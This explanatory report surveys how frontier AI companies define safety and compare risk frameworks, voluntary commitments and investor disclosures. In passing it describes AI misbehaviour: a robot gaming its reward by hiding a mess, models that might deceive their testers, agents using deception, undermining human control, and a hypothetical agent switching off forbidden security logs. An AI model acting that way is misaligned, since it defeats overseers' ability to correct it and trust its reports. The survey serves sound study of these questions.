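# How AI companies define AI safety and which safety work they prioritise

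## What "AI safety" covers and how company priorities can be studied

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. The companies that build these systems now do much of this work, and they use the term loosely. A company may call a chatbot safe because it refuses to write insults, and may also have a "safety team" that checks whether the chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. These two kinds of work have little in common apart from the name, and a company can put great effort into one and almost none into the other.

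The companies that matter most for this subject are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok). Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek are prominent Chinese developers. Microsoft and Amazon train their own models and also sell access to other companies' models.

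Researchers do not agree on a definition either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus in practice about what makes a topic part of the field. They favour the widest definition, which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, because people can then judge each effort on its merits instead of by its label. However, a definition this wide may not help companies rank safety work, which they have to do when they have a release date.

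### Five uses of the word

In engineering, safety usually means that a product does its job without hurting anyone. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, applied a similar idea to machine learning. (Dario Amodei, then at Google, later co-founded Anthropic.) They were concerned with accidents: a designer has a task in mind, and the system produces harmful and unexpected results. Their running example was an office cleaning robot that can go wrong in five ways:

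- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (a side effect).
- It covers up a mess so that its sensors no longer detect one (reward hacking, or gaming the score).
- It throws out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers, because nobody has time to check every item (a failure of oversight).
- It experiments with a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration).
- It carries office habits onto a factory floor (a change of environment).

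Amodei and colleagues set aside privacy, security, fairness and economics as separate problems. They also thought people could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligent machines. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues widened the scope to include monitoring and the safety of the broader setting in which a system operates.

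Companies also use "safety" to mean blocking harmful content and misuse, such as requests for abusive content, sexual images of children, malicious code or instructions for weapons. This usage owes a good deal to the "trust and safety" teams that moderate internet platforms. It also draws on a training goal called harmlessness, which Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic listed alongside helpfulness and truthfulness. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) describes harmlessness as one of the three pillars of how leading developers train their models. Some researchers would call much of this work security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reserves "safety" for unintended harm in settings where nobody is attacking the system, which excludes deliberate misuse.

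Responsible AI is the older corporate label for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in a statement for the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that the company's "principled and human-centered approach" dates to 2016. An academic community with its own conference formed around the same topics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that AI safety researchers often treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to their field or outside it.

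Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its developers and users intended, and misalignment is the failure to do so. The usage comes from theorists, including some at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that helped to shape the early field. They worried that future systems more capable than people would lead to loss of control, where people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. In its published safety roadmap, Anthropic separates "safeguards", which are meant to prevent dangerous use of its models, from "alignment" work, which is meant to ensure that the models do not cause harm autonomously. Specialists in older safety-critical fields object to equating safety with alignment. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have conflated the two, whereas safety in fields such as defence depends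 on context and concerns specific hazards, so nobody can assess it "in general".

In the last usage, "AI safety" means protection against catastrophe and attacks on national security. Companies pursue this mainly through frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing their strongest models for severe risks and for responding when a model fails a test. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and eleven more companies had followed by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers most often covered are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

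Companies revise their frameworks over time. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its own up to May 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Meta has renamed its document the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites it under that title. OpenAI (2026) kept its earlier Preparedness Framework as the foundation and added a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match new laws in California and the European Union.

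These usages overlap because alignment classifies harm by its cause, catastrophe by its size, and misuse by the user's intention. If a terrorist builds a weapon with the help of an obedient model, that is a catastrophe without misalignment. A model that flatters its users against its developer's wishes is misaligned but may do no great damage.

### A chatbot gives the wrong dose

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller to give a toddler, and the chatbot answers with the adult dose.

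In terms of reliability, this is clearly a safety failure, because the designer wanted accurate help and a child may come to harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats such faults this way and gives false medical information as an example of a harmful system failure. A team that blocks misuse might see nothing wrong, since the parent asked an innocent question and the answer contained no forbidden material. That team would be concerned if a user had asked for a dangerous dose to poison someone and received the same number. Responsible-AI staff would want to know whether the error is more common in Spanish than in English, and whether the company had warned parents about the chatbot's limits.

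Alignment researchers classify a model's wrong answer about a dose by its cause. If the model never learned the right dose, the error is a gap in its knowledge. It is a minor case of misalignment if the model had learned the right dose but gave another because training had rewarded confident answers over careful ones.

Under the catastrophe reading, the fault is a product quality problem. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as more than 1,000 deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, according to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins and Saeri, 2025). One child's overdose is far below that threshold. If a popular chatbot repeated the error to millions of parents, the deaths might pass 1,000, but the framework still would not cover bad medical advice. METR lists the framework's subjects as biological and chemical threats,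 cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may well work hard on medical accuracy, but that work has to happen under another policy.

### Central and peripheral risks

This report calls a risk central if it can delay, restrict or stop a model under the company's own rules. A peripheral risk is one that the company acknowledges or works on but that cannot by itself stop a model under those rules. Companies do not use these terms, and the line between central and peripheral risks varies by company.

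Most frontier developers have only a few candidates for central risks. Their frameworks focus mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour by models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Coggins and Saeri compared OpenAI's framework with a large catalogue of AI risks and found that the framework calls for evaluating only a small minority of them. Cohere, a Canadian developer, is one exception, as its framework includes illegal discrimination among the harms it covers. However, METR found no condition in Cohere's framework for halting deployment or development, so the inclusion of discrimination does not show that it could delay or stop a Cohere model.

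A harm can be peripheral and still receive attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical reports and model documentation of seven leading American and Chinese model series from 2022 to 2025 for keywords on a range of harms. Discrimination and hate speech were a primary consideration from the start, while CBRN and cyber threats gained attention over the last two years of the period. Addiction to chatbots and loss of skills from relying on them hardly came up, so for those years they may not qualify even as peripheral. The method is crude, as Chalkidis and Søgaard accept, because it counted a mention whether the company had tested for the harm, tried to reduce it or merely discussed it.

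### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Two sets of voluntary promises served as a model for much of what came later. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as listed in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023)) agreed to eight commitments with the US government, and eight more companies joined in September. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), groups the commitments under safety, security and trust. Companies agreed to red-teaming before major releases, in which insiders and outsiders attack a model to find its faults. The tests were to cover weapons, cyber capabilities, control of physical systems and self-replication, as well as bias and discrimination. Companies would share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights (the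 numbers that make up a trained model) and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They would also mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what each new model can and cannot do, prioritise research on bias and privacy, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The commitments on particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. No commitment required a company to hold a model back because of a test result.

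At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, accepted a narrower and stricter set of commitments, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks, set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, and explain how it would keep its models below them. If no safeguard was sufficient, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also agreed to explain how outsiders take part in judging the risks, and to be open about all this unless openness would increase the risks or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information.

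The 2023 text listed bias alongside weapons as a subject for red-teaming. In the 2024 Seoul text, the promise to stop applied only to severe risks, and "societal risks" moved to a preamble on current best practice, as a subject for research. The Seoul text doesn't define a severe risk, though, and signatories did not all understand it the same way. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, welcomed the industry's growing attention to "the most pressing concerns" and listed misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop. Finding out whether companies kept either set of promises requires looking at what they did.

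The promise of public reports did much to establish the system card, a document that a company publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. It developed from the "model card", which researchers proposed in 2018. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta formalised the broader version, reasoning that risk arises in the whole product as well as in the model. Coverage is patchy. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, audited 14 widely used image and video generators. Among those with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and abuse material. Midjourney and Grok Imagine had no public card, though they may still have safeguards.

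### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

A company can say it worries about biological weapons whether or not it does, so public statements are weak evidence of its priorities. Spending, staffing and delayed releases are stronger evidence because they require the company to give something up. A developer that holds back a finished model for two months gives its rivals two months to win over its customers, and it will not do that often for a risk it considers minor. Even then, the motive may be unclear. Companies also postpone releases because they lack computing power or the product is not ready, and citing safety instead makes them look better.

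*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. It found many commitments too vague for anyone to predict what the company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word, even though frameworks contain rules and so should be firmer than statements.

The larger difficulty is that companies control most of what outsiders see, because they choose which tests to run and which results to publish. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely covers the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result, and they are sceptical of firms "checking their own homework". Openness may also be declining. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, and the average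 fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall probably comes from new questions and newly added companies, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored lower than the year before, with losses from 2 points at Amazon to 37 at Mistral. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, which makes it hard to work out how much of a company's computing goes to safety.

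Court records and employees' testimony can get around this control, but they are biased in a different way, because lawsuits begin in disputes and people who speak publicly about an employer often have a grievance. Lobbying shows which rules a company will spend money to support or defeat, though a company may oppose a law because it is badly drafted, even if it takes the risk seriously. If a developer's statements point to one risk and its budget and release decisions point to another, the budget and decisions deserve more weight because they require the company to give something up.

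## How companies define safety in public statements

AI companies define safety in essays, codes of conduct for their models and reports to shareholders. These texts are weak evidence of a company's priorities, but they show what it thinks can go wrong and which harms it leaves for others to address.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI think can go wrong

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from the forecast that AI might equal or surpass people at most intellectual work within a decade. Anthropic based this on two trends. Developers had been increasing the computing power behind their largest models about tenfold a year, and larger models had become predictably more capable. Anthropic saw two dangers in AI reaching this level.

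The first danger is technical. Nobody knows how to train a very powerful system to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless, and people may not notice when the training has failed. Anthropic compares these people to a chess novice, who cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The second danger is social. Rapid progress could disrupt employment, economies and the balance of power between nations, and start races in which companies or governments deploy systems they have no good reason to trust. A catastrophe could then come from a system that pursues dangerous goals or makes an innocent mistake where the stakes are high.

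Anthropic also lists toxicity, bias, unreliability, dishonesty and flattery as ways models already diverge from their creators' intentions. It expects these faults to matter more as AI spreads, and thinks some of them may be early forms of the problems that human-level systems will have. It gives deliberate misuse much less space, mentioning it mainly as one of the risks that would remain if alignment turned out to be easy. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons, although they became a main subject of its safety framework six months later.

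OpenAI defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". The definition comes from OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a later statement of principles, and the company repeats it in OpenAI's *Hello World*, the opening post of its alignment blog. OpenAI expects three kinds of failure:

- Human misuse covers censorship, surveillance, propaganda and scams, as well as malicious harm on a new scale.
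- Misaligned AI covers any behaviour out of line with human values, instructions, goals or intentions, from an unwelcome side effect to the undermining of human control.
- Societal disruption covers inequality, social tension and shifts in values, along with the risk that authoritarian states use AI better than democracies do.

This puts much more emphasis on misuse than Anthropic did in 2023. OpenAI's definition of safety is also unusually broad, and it suits a company with products to sell. If safety includes enabling benefits, then releasing a useful model is safety work, and withholding it reduces safety. Aircraft manufacturers do not normally count the benefits of travel towards their safety records. OpenAI's view has some merit, since some people would come to harm if a chatbot refused every medical question. But under this definition almost any release can count as a contribution to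 safety, which makes the word less useful for judging whether a particular release was wise.

### Whether releasing a model makes the next one safer

The two companies disagree most about what to do with a finished model. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to arrive in a sudden leap. It therefore treated early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant, and at first withheld its GPT-2 model for fear of malicious use. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and believes the best way to prepare for the next model is to release the current one, watch how people use and misuse it, and correct what goes wrong. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. It says that people who expected a sudden leap saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those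 who expected gradual change saw it as a chance to learn.

Anthropic also believes in learning by experiment, but the experiments it describes depend more on having large models than on having customers. It argues that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety techniques do not work on small models, so someone who cares about safety has to build large ones. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for research, and began releasing Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic admits that this kind of safety research could speed up the spread of dangerous technology, and calls the trade-off a balancing act.

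The value of iterative deployment depends on whether lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones. OpenAI accepts that these lessons are not definitive, but it builds its strategy on gradual change. Anthropic is more doubtful, because a system that understands its own situation might deceive the people testing it. The company warns that the worst case could look like the best case until very powerful systems exist. Iterative deployment should work well for failures that are visible, limited and reversible, such as flattery or a new kind of scam. It offers much less protection against a failure that the model conceals, or against an attack that kills thousands of people the first time it succeeds.

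Anthropic also describes three scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are nearly good enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem has no solution, nobody should develop very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job is to collect the evidence and warn others. The company thinks it should act as if the pessimistic scenario may be true until it has good evidence against it. It therefore pursues a portfolio of research that would be of some use in all three scenarios, including work on reading a model's internal computations and on using AI to help people supervise AI.

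OpenAI layers several imperfect safeguards so that all of them have to fail before anyone comes to harm. If a model's risks outweighed its benefits, OpenAI might test it in a secure setting, offer it only to trusted users, or release tools the model developed instead of the model itself. OpenAI does not describe a case in which it would stop building. Some of its newer publications have a more worried tone. *Research and releases* lists a framework for reporting misalignment, with six initial reports, and an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

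Anthropic and OpenAI both leave out their own incentives. In a personal note titled *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Andy Matuschak complains that Anthropic does not discuss what its founders, funders and employees stand to gain from going faster, or whether other laboratories would pay attention to its safety research. The first complaint seems fair, because Anthropic concedes that working on AI may have biased its staff's forecasts but does not mention investors. The second is only partly fair, because Anthropic does discuss races and the risk of adding to them. OpenAI leaves out more. The only rivalry it describes is between authoritarian and democratic states, and it does not mention that it has competitors.

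The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects to both OpenAI's strategy and the way OpenAI communicates it. The essay argues that companies should join the public debate about whether superintelligence "will kill everyone". OpenAI comes closest to that subject when it mentions "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". Zvi Mowshowitz is kinder in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, calling OpenAI's document strong if one accepts its assumptions, but he rejects several of them.

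### Where other developers draw the line

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower scope. It covers only harms large enough to damage humanity significantly, and sorts them into four groups by cause. In misuse, a person intends the harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. In a mistake, the system does harm without knowing it. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations and systems interact and no single one is at fault.

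The paper deals in detail only with misuse and misalignment. Against misuse, the plan is to find dangerous abilities early and keep them away from attackers through security, access restrictions and monitoring. Against misalignment, the plan is for developers to try to train a model that shares their aims, then add monitoring and access controls that should limit the damage if the training has failed. The paper leaves mistakes largely to ordinary engineering, so its main plan doesn't cover a chatbot that recommends an adult's dose of painkiller for a toddler. The plan also leaves out structural risks, such as races between companies and the concentration of power. That is reasonable in a technical paper, because no training method will fix these risks, but it means that a company can have a detailed safety plan that barely covers competition in its own industry.

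Microsoft's definition of safety centres on human control. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes very capable systems that work on particular problems within limits, and contrasts them with a highly autonomous "unbounded and unlimited entity". It presents humanity's loss of control as the harm to avoid, open-ended autonomy as the cause, and limits designed into the system as the remedy.

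In September 2026, Microsoft turned this into a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. The draft runs to 37 pages and should guide Microsoft's own models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft bans certain actions outright, and Microsoft has asked for feedback on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

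Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Suppose an AI agent can repair a server quickly only by switching off security logs that its rules forbid it to touch. Under the code, it should leave the server broken and report the problem. This instruction is clearer than those in most statements of principle, and outsiders could test whether a model follows it. But Microsoft had not yet trained a model on the draft when it published it, so for now the code describes only how Microsoft wants its models to behave.

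Suleyman's position is also good for Microsoft's business. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* accepts that his concern is genuine, and notes that Microsoft sells mostly to businesses, which want software that automates complex tasks and stays under their control. When a position serves both safety and sales, a public statement of it cannot show which matters more to the company.

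Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) addresses other harms, and covers sensitive conversations between people and chatbots, AI-enabled fraud against older adults, and languages that are scarce in training data. A reader would need both this report and the draft code to see that Microsoft's stated concerns include superintelligence as well as harms to older people and teenagers.

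The remaining developers differ more widely:

- **xAI.** When Elon Musk introduced the company in July 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be one that tries to understand the universe, because such a system would find humanity too interesting to destroy. This treats a lack of curiosity or honesty as the main hazard and leaves out misuse. It is also a weak argument, since biologists find laboratory mice interesting.
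- **Meta.** In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. The danger he dwelt on was AI that replaces large parts of society, and his remedy was to give everyone a personal superintelligence. He did not explain how to stop people misusing it.
- **Mistral.** Arthur Mensch, who runs this French developer, told the New York Times in April 2024 that he did not believe in AGI. He saw a more immediate threat in the influence of American AI companies on other cultures. Few larger rivals would list their own dominance as a hazard.
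- **Baidu.** In its 2025 environmental and social report, the Chinese search and AI company wrote about generated content that spreads bias, violence or terrorism, and about the energy its models consume. Its remedy for the first is content governance. Chinese rules make providers of public AI services responsible for what their systems generate, which may explain the emphasis.

Chalkidis and Søgaard included the technical documents of Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and xAI's Grok in their keyword search. Accuracy was a common concern in the documents they searched. Their search terms did not include misalignment, so their results cannot show whether the Chinese developers or xAI write about it less than Anthropic does.

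### What 200 large companies acknowledge

Essays by a few prominent developers may not be typical of the industry. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents from these 200 companies, including an annual report from each, and looked for any statement in which a company recognised one of 24 AI risks, whether or not it described doing anything about the risk.

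A language model coded the relevant passages, and human reviewers checked the result for every company and every risk. On a test sample of 500 passages, the model agreed with the human coders somewhat more closely than the coders agreed with one another. The researchers invited the companies to correct any errors, and 16 replied.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, compared with an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. The average company in the top 100 acknowledged about three of the 24 risks. Discrimination was the most commonly acknowledged, followed by weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity, a category that includes copyright disputes.

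Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI, and they acknowledged about eight risks each. Eleven of the 13 (85%) named discrimination, but only two (15%) named misalignment. Google's parent company, Alphabet, mentioned it only briefly, noting in its May 2024 safety framework that misaligned AI "may require additional Framework components". IBM gave a fuller account in a guide to AI agents, which covered agents that use deception to reach a goal.

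To judge whether companies were naming the right risks, Saeri and colleagues used a companion study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 experts rated the same risks in three anonymous rounds, and after each round they could read one another's reasons and change their ratings. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (races that put speed ahead of safety), weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. "Dangerous capabilities" here means abilities such as deception, hacking and self-copying, whether the harm comes from a malicious user, a misaligned system or an accident.

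The table compares what companies acknowledged with the panel's estimates of the chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. Severe harm begins at about 100 deaths or $100 million in losses.

| Risk | 100 largest companies | 13 general-purpose developers | Experts' estimate of severe or catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 85% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 62% | 50% |
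| Loss of privacy | 26% | 69% | 44% |
| False information | 16% | 46% | 52% |
| AI security vulnerabilities | 15% | 69% | 44% |
| Toxic content | 9% | 54% | 29% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 31% | 54% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 8% | 47% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 15% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The 100 largest companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts rated as more severe. The rank correlation between acknowledgement and severity was -0.16, where 1 means the two rankings are the same and -1 means one reverses the other. The margin of error is wide, from -0.54 to 0.28, because the comparison covers only 23 risks. (The researchers dropped the welfare of AI systems, which the experts had found hard to rate.) The result rules out a close match between the two rankings, but not a weak relationship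 in either direction.

The experts gave discrimination and misalignment almost the same chance of causing severe or catastrophic harm, so the gap between 85% for discrimination and 15% for misalignment does not show that developers put a minor risk ahead of a major one. Races between developers and the centralisation of power are stronger evidence that developers overlook major risks. The panel put the chance of severe harm from each at about half, and none of the 100 companies mentioned either. In the whole sample of 200, only Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch information company, acknowledged competitive dynamics, warning readers that some AI vendors might cut corners to stay competitive.

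The panel's ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than its percentages. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new safeguards are introduced, such as one causing more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Even at 10% each, 18 independent risks would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The risks are not independent, since an AI-designed weapon could count under several headings, but few people who put the overall chance at 85% would naturally divide it among 18 risks. Saeri and colleagues caution that the numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Some experts may also have been thinking of deaths and others of losses, and $100 billion in losses is far easier to imagine than a million deaths.

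### Why reports to investors name different risks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give misalignment a prominent place in what they write about safety, but the 13 listed developers hardly mention it in their documents. One possible reason is that the documents have different readers. Annual reports made up 223 of the 539 documents, and the researchers left out model cards, where developers report many of their tests.

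In the United States, a listed company must tell investors about the risks of buying its shares. Warning them also gives the company some protection if the share price falls and shareholders sue. These rules encourage companies to disclose dangers to themselves, particularly those already covered by laws that courts enforce, such as discrimination, privacy violations and copyright infringement. A race between AI developers, by contrast, might endanger the public while raising a company's share price.

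The filings quoted by Saeri and colleagues fit this explanation. Meta warned investors about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, and about the theft of its source code and model weights. Nvidia mentioned defects and unintended bias in AI products that it or its partners sell. Apple mentioned the accidental disclosure of personal data and the use of copyrighted material in training. In all these cases the company itself could lose money, customers or a lawsuit. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, whom Saeri and colleagues cite, also found in an earlier study of US annual filings that companies mainly discussed legal and competitive concerns.

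Microsoft has emphasised different AI risks to different audiences. In its annual report, it told investors that algorithms may be flawed and datasets biased. In a voluntary report under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, it discussed models that could help someone attack critical infrastructure. It warned users of Copilot, its AI assistant, about hate symbols in generated images and about relying too heavily on the answers. These differences suggest that the annual report is a poor guide to the company's overall priorities.

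What a risk category means also depends on whom a statement is written for. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked second among the 100 largest companies, but not all of the entries concerned AI-designed weapons. PepsiCo feared becoming a victim of criminals who use AI to write better malware, and T-Mobile of attackers who use it to evade detection. Google's framework addressed the risk of its own models helping to carry out an attack. The study counts all three companies as acknowledging the same risk. Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if the experts thought their sector was vulnerable to it, but no more likely to do so if the experts thought the companies were responsible for addressing it.

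Fear of liability is a less convincing explanation for why misalignment is usually missing from the list, and probably does more to explain why discrimination is always on it. A plaintiff could quote a frank admission about misalignment in court, but Anthropic and OpenAI both discuss misalignment on their public websites, where a plaintiff's lawyer can find it as easily as in an annual report.

Saeri and colleagues sampled listed companies, which at the time excluded OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The 13 "general-purpose developers" include Nvidia, Apple, Samsung, AMD, Salesforce and China Mobile, for which general-purpose models are a sideline. Only Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba had developing such models as their main role in AI. The result therefore applies more to large technology companies that also build general-purpose models than to frontier developers.

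As a rough correction, adding OpenAI and Anthropic would raise the count for misalignment from two of 13 to four of 15. Including Microsoft's draft code, which came out after the researchers had closed their collection, would make it five of 15, or a third. The count for discrimination would still be at least 12 of 15, since Anthropic names bias among its concerns. The missing companies therefore explain part of the gap, but most of it remains.

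The different readers don't explain everything either. The collection included some technical documents, such as Amazon's safety framework. In it, Amazon discussed AI that automates AI research but, by the researchers' count, did not acknowledge misalignment. The categories of misalignment and dangerous capabilities overlap, so the researchers might have counted a company that wrote about misaligned systems under dangerous capabilities. Even so, no more than five of the 13 developers acknowledged either one. As of early 2026, most large listed developers really had published little about AI that acts against its makers' intentions.

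The filings leave a gap in this explanation. Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia all have large businesses that would survive an embarrassing model, so misalignment may not look like a serious financial risk to them. But if a developer sells little except access to its models, a model that deceived customers would threaten the whole company. It would have to warn investors about misalignment for the same reason Apple warns them about copyright.

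## Which risks can stop a release under company frameworks

A safety framework binds a company more tightly than an essay or annual report because the company states in advance what it will do if a test goes badly. Some developers had not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve that existed. Mistral and Zhipu AI had promised one at the Seoul summit, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had not promised one.

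### From a risk to a decision

Most frameworks have five steps: the company chooses risks, sets a threshold for each, tests its models, adds safeguards and decides whether those safeguards are good enough. OpenAI went through all five steps for the risk of cyberattacks in 2026.

Companies choose risks mainly by threat modelling, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). (The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) Analysts start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work out what an attacker would need from a model to cause it. They also start with what a model can do and work out what harm might follow.

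OpenAI sets two thresholds for each risk it tracks. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

A test is useful only if it shows the most a model can do. A model that fails a hacking test because it lacks the right tools may succeed if a criminal provides them. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include a commitment to test models' full capabilities.

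If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards. Some protect the model's weights from theft, and others limit what users can do, through filters, monitoring or restricting access to approved customers. The company then has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, but the standards are vague enough that two careful people could disagree about the same filter. OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

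In August 2026, OpenAI thought its model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20% and began to rewrite the framework itself, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. OpenAI required stronger safeguards, which made the release more expensive but did not prevent it.

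When a company rewrites its rules while a model approaches the limit, outsiders will often struggle to tell whether it is learning from experience or moving the limit. xAI gave more cause for suspicion in 2025, when it published a final framework in August without the specific capability thresholds in its draft. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

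Nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting a release. They could therefore finish training a dangerous model as long as they did not release it, even though someone could still steal it or employees could use it.

### Which risks each company includes

The table compares the risks for which seven companies have set thresholds or similar tiers. Anthropic's row describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company still listed as current on 2 December 2026. OpenAI has two rows because it wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. The other five rows follow METR's comparison of December 2025, and some of their entries may have changed since.

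| Framework | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Misalignment or loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Chemical and biological | Yes | Yes | Studied, no threshold | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Not separately | Yes | Yes |
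| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Chemical and biological | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Not separately | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes, under autonomy | Partly, under autonomy | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Every company includes chemical and biological weapons. Surprisingly, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the subjects of the previous policy and a rival has classified one of its own models as Critical in this area.

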